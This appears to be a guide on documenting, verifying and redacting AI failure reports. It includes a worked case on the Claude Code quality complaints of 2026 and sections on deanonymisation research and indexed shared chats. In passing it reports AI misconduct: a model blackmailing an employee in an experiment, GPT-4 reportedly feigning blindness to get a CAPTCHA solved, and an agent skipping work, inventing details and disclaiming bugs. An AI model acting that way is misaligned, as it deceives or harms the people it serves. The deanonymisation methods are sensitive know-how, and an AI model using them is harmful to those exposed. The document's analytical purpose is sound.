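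Checking the facts in an explanation doesn't solve the problem. In the study of wrong decisions, the models quoted the figures correctly but presented the mistake as caution about cost or as following the forecast. Users sometimes ask instead what would have changed the answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to suggest changes too large to be informative, and that their suggestions can also mislead.

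How a model responds to an error also depends on who appears to have made it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested nine models with the same wrong claim and changed only its label. The models openly rejected the claim far more often when it was labelled as coming from a user or a tool than when it appeared as their own thought. A model that defends its answer may therefore criticise the same text when a user pastes it into a new chat.

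Some of a commercial chatbot's reports about itself may be accurate, but a user has no way to tell them from invented ones. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers planted known concepts in models' internal activity and found that the models could sometimes report their own states accurately. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that training can make a model's explanations follow its behaviour even as that behaviour changes. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a believable self-report must match the behaviour and be causally connected to it. In its experiments, faithful reports emerged much later in training than the behaviour they described. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues from recent experiments that a model can contain information about an error without that information being available to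 its self-assessment.

A model's explanation is best treated as a guess to test. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) does this by varying the input and watching what changes. If the chatbot's explanation is that the scan of the lease was blurry, the tenant can upload a clean text version and run another batch. *ReplayRCA* (2026) similarly accepts a diagnosis of an agent's failure only if acting on it makes the agent succeed more often than it would have anyway. When current frontier models diagnosed failures afterwards, they repaired about half of the systematic ones.

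A suspected cause should also predict failures elsewhere. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to build new tasks that kept the suspected cause but changed the surroundings, then check whether the error came back. Starting from 1,244 failures, they could distinguish agents that planned without acting from agents that stopped before delivering a file. Both would look like "didn't finish the job" in an ordinary complaint.

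### Role-play and leading questions

A language model continues the text it is given, so a user who sets up a story about a rogue AI will often get responses in that character. A user may do this unintentionally by asking, for example, "Are you angry that they keep you locked up?" The question already contains the captivity, the captors and the anger, so the model can continue the story just by agreeing.

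Summerfield and colleagues discuss a well-known experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee over an affair. They compare models to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home. The experimenters themselves say the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The experiment showed that the model could blackmail someone but gave little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

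According to one story, GPT-4 decided to hire a worker through the site TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. In fact, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

Role-play does not excuse every result. If a chatbot gives working instructions for a weapon because the user asked for a scene in a novel, someone could still use them to build it. The report should include the request for the scene so readers can judge how much it matters.

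### The LaMDA interview of June 2022

Blake Lemoine worked for Google's Responsible AI organisation and believed that LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, was sentient. On 11 June 2022 he published what he called an interview with it, which he and an unnamed colleague had conducted. According to Euronews (2022), he wanted to help people understand LaMDA as a "person". Google had already suspended him, reportedly for breaking its confidentiality policy.

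Lemoine was fairly open about the editing. In the note above the interview, which Futurism quoted, he explained that he and his colleague had joined several chat sessions into one and had edited their own prompts "but never LaMDA's responses". They marked the altered prompts "edited". An internal version that reached the *Washington Post* contained more detail. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reported that this version described nine conversations over two days, with some exchanges reordered and tangents removed. The editors wanted the result to be "enjoyable to read" and considered it faithful to the originals.

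Readers could not check that because they did not have the original prompts, the missing passages or the original order, and they could not try LaMDA themselves. The missing prompts matter in the most quoted exchange. Lemoine assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. LaMDA replied, "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." The published question is leading, but it is marked "edited", so readers do not know the exact wording that LaMDA answered.

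Joining the sessions caused another problem. The editors believed that LaMDA produced a different persona in each conversation. If so, the speaker in the published interview is a composite that did not exist in any single chat.

The questioner's behavior also seems to have affected the answers. In *I like to talk* (2022), users of the forum MetaFilter quoted the *Post* reporter's account of talking to LaMDA. The first attempt produced mechanical replies. Lemoine told the reporter, "You never treated it like a person", and the second attempt, with his guidance on phrasing, went more smoothly. Lemoine took this as a sign that LaMDA was telling the reporter what the reporter wanted to hear, an explanation that would also cover his own interview.

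In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher Chalmers describes how Reed Berkowitz put Lemoine's question to another model, GPT-3, with "not" inserted before "sentient." Answers from different runs included "Yes, I'm not sentient" and "Well, I am sentient." Chalmers concludes that such fragile reports are not compelling evidence of consciousness, particularly from a model that learned from countless human conversations about consciousness. A complete transcript would have let people judge Lemoine's interview fairly, but it would not have settled whether the model was conscious.

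A model's denials of sentience are no better as evidence than its claims of it. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that was asked whether there was something it was like to be that model. In its reasoning trace, the model mentioned the "typical stance" before it settled on no.

### Warning early or reproducing first

Some people want to publish a failure as soon as they see it. Their best argument is that waiting can do more harm than a false alarm. Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney almost three months before it became widely known. A rare failure may not recur in twenty tries, and some failures, such as an agent deleting a database, are too harmful to reproduce. Summerfield and colleagues partly agree. They write that models change every few months and that a study with every possible control may arrive too late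 to matter.

They still think the field has leaned too far towards speed. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of wrong calls can show which. They cite as a warning the 1970s research that seemed to show apes learning sign language. It rested largely on striking anecdotes until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unintentionally prompting the signs. Funding for ape language research then collapsed, which suggests that a run of overstated warnings could also hurt people who later have a sound one.

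Labelling a report's certainty, for example as "seen once, not yet repeated", lets the developer start investigating and helps other readers judge how much to believe. On the first day, the user can publish only what happened, then add claims about frequency or cause once there is evidence for them.

But labels get lost. Summerfield and colleagues point to research notes that their authors called preliminary but others cited as firmer evidence. The label therefore belongs in the headline or first sentence, and also on the screenshot itself, so that it stays visible when someone reposts only the picture.

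### Correcting or withdrawing a report

The right correction depends on which claim was wrong. If a later test shows that memory was not the cause, the user withdraws the explanation and keeps the count. If the failure doesn't recur in 60 attempts, the original record still stands, and the user adds the new result with its date and model version. The user withdraws the whole report only if the failure did not occur, for instance because the log was fake or the "invented" clause was actually on page nine of the lease.

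A correction goes at the top of the original post, with the date, the old claim, the new one and the reason for the change. On sites that don't allow editing, the user can reply to the original post and pin the reply to their profile. Quietly deleting the post is worse, because screenshots will keep circulating with nothing to contradict them. The exception is a post that exposes someone's private information, which should come down at once.

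The user should then contact everyone who repeated the claim, including reporters, incident databases and the company. Otherwise the old claim may stay in their accounts, as the claim of permanent loss did in the Replit case.

A correction also needs as much care as the original claim. Later in June 2022, Lemoine corrected a story that he had hired a lawyer for LaMDA. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports his claim that LaMDA had asked him to find a lawyer, and that he only introduced them before the chatbot did the hiring. This corrected a detail about Lemoine but added a much larger claim about LaMDA, again without a log that anyone could check.

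## A worked case: the Claude Code session logs of early 2026

In early 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came to believe it had become careless. Fortune (2026) reported complaints that it ignored instructions, took shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work. Two engineers backed the complaints with counts from thousands of session files. Anthropic disputed part of their explanation, then published its own findings three weeks after the report appeared. Both sides gave dates and figures, so outsiders can compare the users' logs with the company's account.

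### Whose logs they were

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo filed a public bug report, issue 42796, on Claude Code's GitHub page. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she is a senior director at the chip company AMD and leads engineers who build compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a chip. In the issue's title, she called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". The issue drew more than 2,200 reactions within days.

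Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo on an open-source compiler called IREE, published the full analysis as benvanik (2026) in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It has the same totals as the issue: 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks (passages of the model's written reasoning). The files run from 30 January to 1 April.

The logs seem to come mostly or entirely from one engineer, although TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* called this AMD's analysis and LeadDev attributed it to Laurenzo. Vanik's opening line mentions "my extensive data" and "my January logs", and a closing note credits "Ben" with building the tools for the analysis. The logs are a large sample of that engineer's work on four projects, but we can't tell from them how many other users had the same trouble.

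### What the analysis counted

A session file lists the agent's tool calls in order, so a short program can count how often the agent read a file and how often it changed one. From 30 January to 12 February, a period Vanik's document labels good, the agent read 6.6 files per edit. It usually looked at the target file, related files and tests before changing anything. From 8 to 23 March, it read 2.0 files per edit.

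A second count measured how often the agent edited a file it had not recently read. This happened in 6.2% of edits in the good period and 33.7% in March. This measure is closer to a fault than the first, because an agent that edits a file without reading it can break the code around the change. Vanik's document describes new code inserted between a comment and the function it explained.

Thinking was harder to measure because its text gradually disappeared from the session files between 5 and 12 March, until every block was blank. Each block still carried a signature, an unreadable string of characters whose length can be counted. In 7,146 blocks that still had both, the lengths of the signature and the visible text had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The analysis used that relationship to estimate the length of the hidden text. The estimated median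 length fell from about 2,200 characters between 30 January and 8 February to about 720 in late February. It was about 560 in the first days of March and about 600 after 12 March.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 8–23 March | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 | A move from exploring code to writing it |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% | Another agent had read the file for it |
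| Whole-file writes, as a share of all changes | 4.9% | 10.0% | New projects, which need new files |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 | A user who has come to expect mistakes |
| Self-corrections such as "oh wait" per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 | Harder tasks |

### Did the agent change, or the work?

The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the good period and 14,900 in March. With that many edits, a rise from 6% to 34% is far too large to be chance, even allowing for edits that cluster in the same session. But Vanik's agents made about thirteen times as many edits in March as in the good period, which was of similar length, so he was using the tool very differently.

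His document acknowledges this. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. In early March he began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and his agents started subagents to do research and review code. Subagents made 26% of March's requests. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, a count based only on the main agent's history could record an edit without a read. The document doesn't explain how such cases were counted. A comparison within one project that excluded subagents would have removed much of this doubt.

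The expansion doesn't explain the first part of the decline well, though. Reads per edit had already fallen from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, and Vanik dates the expansion to early March.

The short baseline is a more serious problem. Vanik wrote that Claude had deleted his January logs, which held much of his work, and that only a summary remained, so no detailed record supports his statement that January was "what I expect". Reads per edit also varied widely within the good period, falling 71% from 21.8 in the week of 26 January, for which only three days of data survive, to 6.3 the following week. The analysis treats a slightly smaller fall, of 70%, as a collapse. More data from January might have shown whether 6.6 was normal for this user.

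The model also changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so the sessions from the last days of January must have used an older model. The published tables don't separate the two models.

### The phrase detector and other weak counts

Vanik had also written a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent is about to finish its turn. It searches the agent's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "not caused by my changes". If it finds one, it prompts the agent to keep working. The document reports that the hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before that date.

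That zero may only reflect when the hook was written. According to the document, each phrase was added to the script after a specific incident, and nobody had needed the hook in the good period. If Vanik wrote it in March, it couldn't have fired in February. He could have searched the February session files for the same phrases in a few minutes, but the document doesn't report such a search. The 173 cases show that the agent used these phrases in March, but not whether it had used them earlier. Some of the phrases may also have been accurate, since code often contains bugs that are older than the session.

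The total is also slightly off. The document's breakdown by phrase type adds up to 149, and its breakdown by day adds up to 176, even though the daily figures supposedly cover only some of the projects.

An appendix on cost has a bigger error. It reports that requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, an 80-fold increase, and attributes much of the rise to wasted work. But the table with these figures also lists 5,608 user prompts for February. Each prompt normally needs at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing from the count. The table mentions such a gap only for January. VibeCodeHQ repeated the 80-fold figure without noticing the problem.

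Some of the most quotable figures come from very small counts. The user's use of the word "simplest" rose by 642%, according to an appendix on his vocabulary. The totals imply about 4 uses before 8 March and 19 after. The observation may still be fair, since the agent's use of the word also rose, from 2.7 to 4.7 per 1,000 tool calls.

Claude itself wrote the analysis, and Vanik joked that any mistakes were Anthropic's fault for not letting it think. Claude's authorship matters little for the counts, because anyone with the session files could rerun them, but it matters more for the interpretation. The analysis introduces all the faults it lists as predictable results of reduced thinking, which is the point it was supposed to establish. It also calls the agent's apologies "unprompted" in a sentence that says they came after the user had pointed out the mistake.

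Its treatment of time of day has the same weakness. Some users suspected that quality dipped during American working hours, but in Vanik's logs after 8 March, estimated thinking was 17.7% shorter outside those hours. The document still concludes that Anthropic was probably rationing thinking when its servers were busy, and cites a recovery late at night. The highest figure in that recovery, at 1 a.m., is based on 13 blocks.

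The document ends with a first-person note in which Claude asks for its "ability to think" back. Claude also concedes there that it can't tell from the inside how deeply it is thinking, so the request adds nothing to the evidence.

### Boris Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on 6 April and copied his reply to the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He thanked Laurenzo for the care in the analysis but disagreed with its main explanation. According to Cherny, the setting that had removed thinking from the session files changed only what users saw and did not affect how much the model thought. He suggested that Claude had read the blank blocks in local files and mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking.

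The users' own estimates support him on the first point. The median estimated length of thinking was about 560 characters just before the text began to disappear and about 600 once it was all gone. If the signature method works, thinking did not shrink while Anthropic was hiding it, so the hiding can't have caused the loss of quality by reducing thought. The document's headline claim, that the hiding "correlates precisely" with the loss, may still be right about the dates.

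Cherny's suggestion about blank blocks is less convincing. The analysis had used signatures to allow for them, and the big fall in estimated thinking came in February, when all of the text was still visible. He offered two changes "in Feb" to explain that fall. Adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February, lets the model vary how long it thinks on each turn instead of using a fixed budget as earlier versions did. The other change lowered the default for effort, a setting that trades longer thinking against speed and cost. By his own account, that change came on 3 March, too late to explain the February fall.

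The remaining explanation is adaptive thinking, and the dates fit well. The analysis's baseline for thinking ends on 8 February, the day before the switch. A model might simply think less when its thinking budget isn't fixed, and Cherny wrote that the new mode tends to work better than fixed budgets. He published no test results, so readers had only his assurance to weigh against one engineer's logs.

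He also listed settings that would restore longer thinking. According to VibeCodeHQ, Laurenzo replied that her group had already tried combinations of effort settings and found no change in the agent's bias towards easy fixes. According to the same account, Cherny confirmed that he knew of no internal change that could have caused the decline. Anthropic later found a bug that was active on that day, but he may well have been unaware of it.

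### Five transcripts sent privately

The most specific finding of that week came from another user, who had sent Anthropic a few conversations privately. Claude Code's `/feedback` command sends a session to the company and gives the user an identifier. The user can post the identifier publicly, but only people with access to Anthropic's records can use it to find the session.

This user posted several identifiers on Hacker News. Cherny, again as bcherny, replied that he had read all five transcripts. The company's records showed that every request had been set to high effort, so the lower default could not have been the cause. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where the agent invented details, including a version number for a payment service and a list of software packages. Turns with deep reasoning had been correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too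 little reasoning to some turns, and suggested a setting that switches it off.

Comparing turns within the same sessions is a better design than comparing February with March, because the user, the project and the settings stay the same. But the sample was small, and the user had picked it for its failures. Cherny didn't report how many turns without reasoning went fine, and there may have been plenty, since many steps in a coding session need little thought.

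The setting he suggested had mixed results. One commenter reported a huge improvement. Another, apparently the one who had sent the transcripts, switched adaptive thinking off but soon posted identifiers for new failures and concluded that the change had not solved the problem.

By then Anthropic had closed issue 42796, and several people on Hacker News asked why the company was investigating a fault in a forum thread while the official report looked settled. One reader defended Cherny, pointing out that his two replies were only about five hours apart and that new data had arrived in between. Still, someone who followed only the GitHub issue could have missed the admission. A link from the closed issue to the new finding would have prevented that.

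### The postmortem of 23 April

On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem that traced the complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code and related products. The company reported no fault in its API.

| Change | Began | Ended | Overlap with Vanik's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | From 4 March to the end |
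| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | The last seven days |
| Instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | None |

Anthropic had lowered the default effort because high effort sometimes made the program appear to freeze. It now called this the wrong tradeoff. The reversal came only a day after Cherny had described medium effort as a sweet spot for most users.

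The idle-session bug came from an attempt to save time and money. When a user returned to a session after an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old thinking once. Instead, it kept clearing it at every turn, so the model worked with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The bug also stopped a cache from making repeated requests cheaper, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early.

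The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Anthropic then removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" and that the models were not the cause. He had eleven idle sessions open as he wrote, so the second fault was not rare for him. He seems right on the general point. Claude Code did get worse for some users in March, partly because of a cut in default effort, which is close to what Laurenzo and Vanik had suspected about thinking.

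The postmortem doesn't confirm their account of February. The earliest cause it identifies began on 4 March, after the sharpest fall in estimated thinking and much of the fall in reads per edit. The short-answer instruction was added two weeks after Laurenzo filed the issue, so it can't have caused anything reported there. Estimated thinking in Vanik's logs was about the same before and after the cut in effort. The company also denied ever intentionally degrading its models, which contradicts the suspicion of rationing, but it published no usage data that would let outsiders check.

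The postmortem's strangest omission is adaptive thinking, which it doesn't mention either as a cause or as a possibility the company had ruled out. Adaptive thinking was the only change that either side had dated to the right part of February, and Cherny had said publicly that his team was investigating it. The February decline could have come from adaptive thinking, the new model, a change in Vanik's work or a mixture of these, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

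According to InfoQ (2026), Reddit users complained that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model. The postmortem does not address this complaint. Fortune (2026) reported that users had felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier replies. LeadDev quoted an outside executive who called the postmortem constructive but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first fault.

Some of that delay has an ordinary explanation. Anthropic began looking at complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, and many staff were not using the same build as customers. Staff missed the idle-session bug even when they tested the public version, because an unrelated change to how the program displayed thinking had suppressed it in most terminal sessions.

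Anthropic thanked users who had sent sessions through `/feedback` or posted specific, reproducible examples for making the fixes possible. It did not mention issue 42796. The issue may have helped prompt the return to high effort five days later, since it was by then the best-known complaint, but Anthropic attributed that decision to customers in general.

### What only Anthropic could see

Vanik's session files were good evidence of what his agents did because they recorded which files the agents read and changed, and when the user stepped in. They could also have helped to check the complaint about Haiku, because session files often record which model produced each message.

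The logs showed much less about what happened between Vanik's computer and the model. Once Anthropic had hidden the thinking, Vanik could estimate its length but not read it. A user could see an invented version number in the log, but confirming that the model had done no reasoning on that turn required Cherny's access. The idle-session bug was especially hard to find from the logs because a conversation could look complete to the user while the request made Anthropic's servers ignore most of the earlier reasoning.

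Users could have learned a little more by recording the traffic between Claude Code and the server. Vanik had already run a proxy, a program that sits between the two, to confirm that no thinking text was arriving. The faulty instruction to discard reasoning was in the outgoing requests, so someone who had saved those as well might have spotted it before Anthropic did. Such recordings contain everything the agent sends, including private code, and need the same care as the session files.

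Only Anthropic could tell whether February was worse for everyone or just for one engineer with an unusual workload. Daily figures for thinking length and reads per edit across all users, separated by model, would probably settle it, and the company could publish them without exposing anyone's conversations. Vanik's document included a smaller request, for each response to come with a count of its thinking tokens (the word fragments that models process), even when the text of the thinking stays hidden. Users would no longer have to estimate the amount of thinking from the length of a signature.

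## Protecting the people who appear in a log

Ordinary chatbot conversations are often about people, unlike coding logs, which are mostly about software. Users paste in a colleague's email, describe a parent's illness or ask what to do about a child. The user can agree to publish their own part of such a log, but the other people in it usually don't know it exists.

### Who can consent

| Person in the log | Whose agreement to ask for | If that isn't possible |
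|---|---|---|
| The user | The user's own, after reading the exact version for publication | Keep the log private |
| Relatives, colleagues and others whom the user mentions | Each person's, for the passages about them | Cut those passages, or make them too general to point to anyone |
| Co-authors of an uploaded document, or people who share the account | That of everyone who wrote part of the text | Summarise their part |
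| Children | A parent's or guardian's, and the child's own if they can follow what publication means | Remove the child and any details that lead to them |
| Someone who has died | The closest relatives' or the executor's | Publish only what the point needs, and protect living people as usual |

Asking for permission can do harm, for example if the log describes a violent partner. The user should then leave that person out of the shared log. A parent's permission is weak when the log concerns the parent's own conduct, and a six-year-old can't foresee how the post will look to classmates ten years later.

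Consent also depends on what people think they are agreeing to. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI tool had asked professionals about using AI at work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed that outsiders could identify some of the scientists interviewed. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called its own redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which sounds like a promise of anonymity. The full consent process isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which message participants took away. Some scientists also criticised their colleagues, who presumably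 hadn't agreed to be discussed in public transcripts.

The law protects the dead unevenly. The EU's main data protection law doesn't cover them, though member states can add their own rules. In December 2026, the US judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on public access to material about the ChatGPT conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and then died by suicide. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), Corley ordered most of the material into the public record and allowed the parties to hide only instructions for making weapons and one person's name. She relied on the public's right to see court records and noted that the press had already published much of the information. A private person who shares a dead relative's log can't rely on that right.

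### Redacting a message

The first decision is what the log has to show. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method for interviews that is a good model here. The method starts by identifying the main topic and sorting the details into those to preserve and those to generalise.

Take this invented message:

> I'm the only school nurse in Lower Harding. My sister Anna Weller, who is 16, started lithium on 3 March and Dr Osei raised her dose on 12 March. Can she take ibuprofen for the knee she hurt in the county hurdles final?

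Suppose the chatbot answers yes, with no warning. That is a serious failure, because ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a dangerous level. To judge the failure, readers need to know both drugs, the recent change of dose and that the patient is a teenager. The user's job in health care may also matter, since a chatbot might answer a nurse differently.

1. Remove direct identifiers from a copy of the log. These are names, phone numbers, email and home addresses, account names and passwords. In the example, Anna Weller becomes `[PERSON A]` and Dr Osei becomes `[DOCTOR]`.

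2. Go through the indirect identifiers. With the names gone, the message still points to the only school nurse in Lower Harding, and through her to her sister. The county's athletics results may list the sister too. Jobs, towns, dates, events and rare illnesses all need this check, and so do details that depend on the speaker's role. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it but could keep it if the speaker only worked there.

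3. Clean the files. A photo of the screen may record where the user took it, and a session file contains folder paths that often include the user's real name. Black boxes drawn over text in a PDF can leave the text underneath, so it is safer to build a new plain-text file. A share link must not appear beside a redacted transcript, because it opens the original.

4. Give the result to a second reader who doesn't know the people, and ask them to spend half an hour trying to identify someone with a search engine. If the user's neighbours or colleagues are likely to see the post, a reader from that circle is useful as well, since they may recognise the story without searching.

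The message now looks like this:

> I'm [a health worker] in [TOWN]. My sister [PERSON A], who is [a teenager], started lithium on [DATE A] and [DOCTOR] raised her dose [nine days later]. Can she take ibuprofen for [an injury]?

The brackets mark every change, and the dates stay the same distance apart. Each person needs the same placeholder throughout the log, including in the chatbot's replies and wherever the user writes "Annie" instead of "Anna", so that readers can tell who is who. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of public conversations with the chatbot Grok, uses numbered placeholders for this reason. A longer cut needs a note giving its size and subject, such as "three messages about travel removed".

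The list matching placeholders to names is as sensitive as the original log, so both belong in an encrypted folder, with a record of who can open it.

### Identifying people from redacted text

Li's study covered the 125 scientists among Anthropic's interviewees. A language model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. A second model, with web search, looked for publications matching each description. Li checked the strongest matches by hand and accepted six. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

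In several interviews, the scientists gradually revealed the details that identified the project as they answered follow-up questions, though they hadn't necessarily been careless in any one answer. Someone who redacts a log one message at a time can miss this kind of gradual disclosure, so the second reader needs the whole conversation.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used a different system to try to deanonymize the same interviews. It proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed past research, and the researchers judged nine correct. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers, so neither study's count is certain.

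Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the rest. Running the agent cost between one and four dollars per profile. People who link to LinkedIn from a forum aren't trying hard to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that these users were probably easier to identify than most.

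Wen and Li tested AI models on people whose identities they already knew. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, collected facts from the web pages those people had linked, and had a model write an invented interview for each. They then removed the direct identifiers and asked 15 configurations of AI models to name the person. The best five correctly identified the person in 47–48% of the interviews. Three models whose weights anyone can download identified 15–28% even without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

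The researchers then tested several kinds of protection on 143 of the interviews, using 12 of the configurations.

| Protection | Characters changed | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | – | 75.1% |
| Software masks names of people, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same, and a model rewords the text | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks picks passages to cut | 2.64% | 35.1% |
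| A model replaces identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After the software masked names, at least one configuration could still identify the person in 85.3% of these interviews. Ordinary details, such as a job combined with a project and a period of years, were enough.

The 85.3% figure covers only 143 interviews, drawn from those that at least one configuration had already solved, and everyone in them had a public web page. It therefore doesn't measure the chance that a stranger can trace a redacted log. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number could be higher, because they could confirm only the matches they found. The risk to someone in a log probably depends heavily on how much of their life is online, which the person redacting it may not know.

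False details protected people about as well as the best cuts, but they are a bad choice for evidence because readers can no longer tell what the user wrote. They also didn't always work, as some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person.

A wrong match can also hurt someone. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model settled on someone else, 81.6% of the time it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview. If such a guess circulates alongside an embarrassing log, the person named has to deny the connection.

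### Can a log be called anonymous?

Calling a log "anonymous" means claiming that no reader can identify the people in it, now or later. Hardly anyone who publishes a log can support that claim. Li points out that the risk grows with time, since a scientist who described an unpublished project may become identifiable once the paper appears. Better models and new web pages can also make people identifiable in a log that passed every test when it was published.

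A user can instead describe what they did: "We removed names, places and exact dates, and a second reader could not identify anyone in half an hour of searching." The people in the log can then judge roughly how much protection they have. The same wording would suit groups that remove identifiers from logs before sharing them, as the Human Line Project does for people harmed by chatbot use.

### Shared chats in search results

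Sharing a log by link can expose the people in it before anyone has redacted it. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who created a share link saw a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", captioned "Allows it to be shown in web searches". The box was unticked by default, so a chat should have reached Google only if the user ticked it.

Fast Company found very personal conversations in Google's results and decided not to link to them or describe them in detail. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 conversations. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, thought it was reasonable for users to misunderstand the box that let search engines list a shared chat, though some commentators found the option clear and were baffled that anyone could misread it. To understand the box, a user had to know that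 a web address can be public yet impossible to guess, and that ChatGPT decides whether search engines may list it. Many people click through such boxes without reading them. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*, OpenAI seems to have stated on its help page at one point that shared links were not designed to appear in public search results, which may have added to the confusion.

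OpenAI removed the checkbox at the end of July but kept share links. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a "short-lived experiment" that had given people too many chances to share things by accident. Search Engine Land reported that the company was also working to remove the indexed chats from search engines.

Removing a page from Google doesn't remove copies saved elsewhere. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that a researcher had already downloaded almost 100,000 of the indexed chats, including what looked like confidential contracts and people's accounts of their relationships. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) then reported that 110,000 shared ChatGPT conversations were saved in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of web pages. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told the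 outlet that the archive would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude those addresses, but that OpenAI had not made one.

Digital Digging sensibly withheld names and links, but it printed the title, in the original language, of a paper that a student had written with ChatGPT's help. Anyone can search for that title, which names a town. The outlet had noticed the same kind of risk in another chat, in which a user in an authoritarian country mocked the president and left enough context for someone to trace them.

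Researchers also used the archive. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) took the addresses of shared chats on five services from the archive's listings, then used an automated browser to open the pages and save 142,808 conversations. Their university's ethics board approved the collection. The researchers removed identifiers with Presidio, a Microsoft tool, and had a language model and human reviewers check the results. They released the data for non-commercial research on condition that nobody tries to identify the users.

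Their ethical case is that users had chosen to share these chats. The checkbox episode weakens it, because people who send a link to a friend haven't necessarily agreed to be in a research collection. Wen and Li used the same tool, Presidio, to mask names in their test. The 85.3% doesn't apply here, because Yan and colleagues added further checks and many of their chats surely contain less about the user than an interview does. Still, this kind of software isn't designed to catch descriptions that identify someone, such as "the school nurse in Lower Harding".

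Researchers have copied the collection for later studies. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used a version with 129,584 conversations, downloaded in August 2026. Deleting a share link today does not delete the copies researchers already have.

The same thing happened with Claude in July 2026. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared chats on Google, some reportedly with names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic said that it doesn't give search engines a list of shared chats and that nobody can guess the links. Both can be true, because a search engine can still find a link that someone has posted on a public page. The phrase soon stopped working, but many of the links stayed live. A user who has shared a private conversation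 with an editor should delete the link as soon as the editor has saved what they need.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

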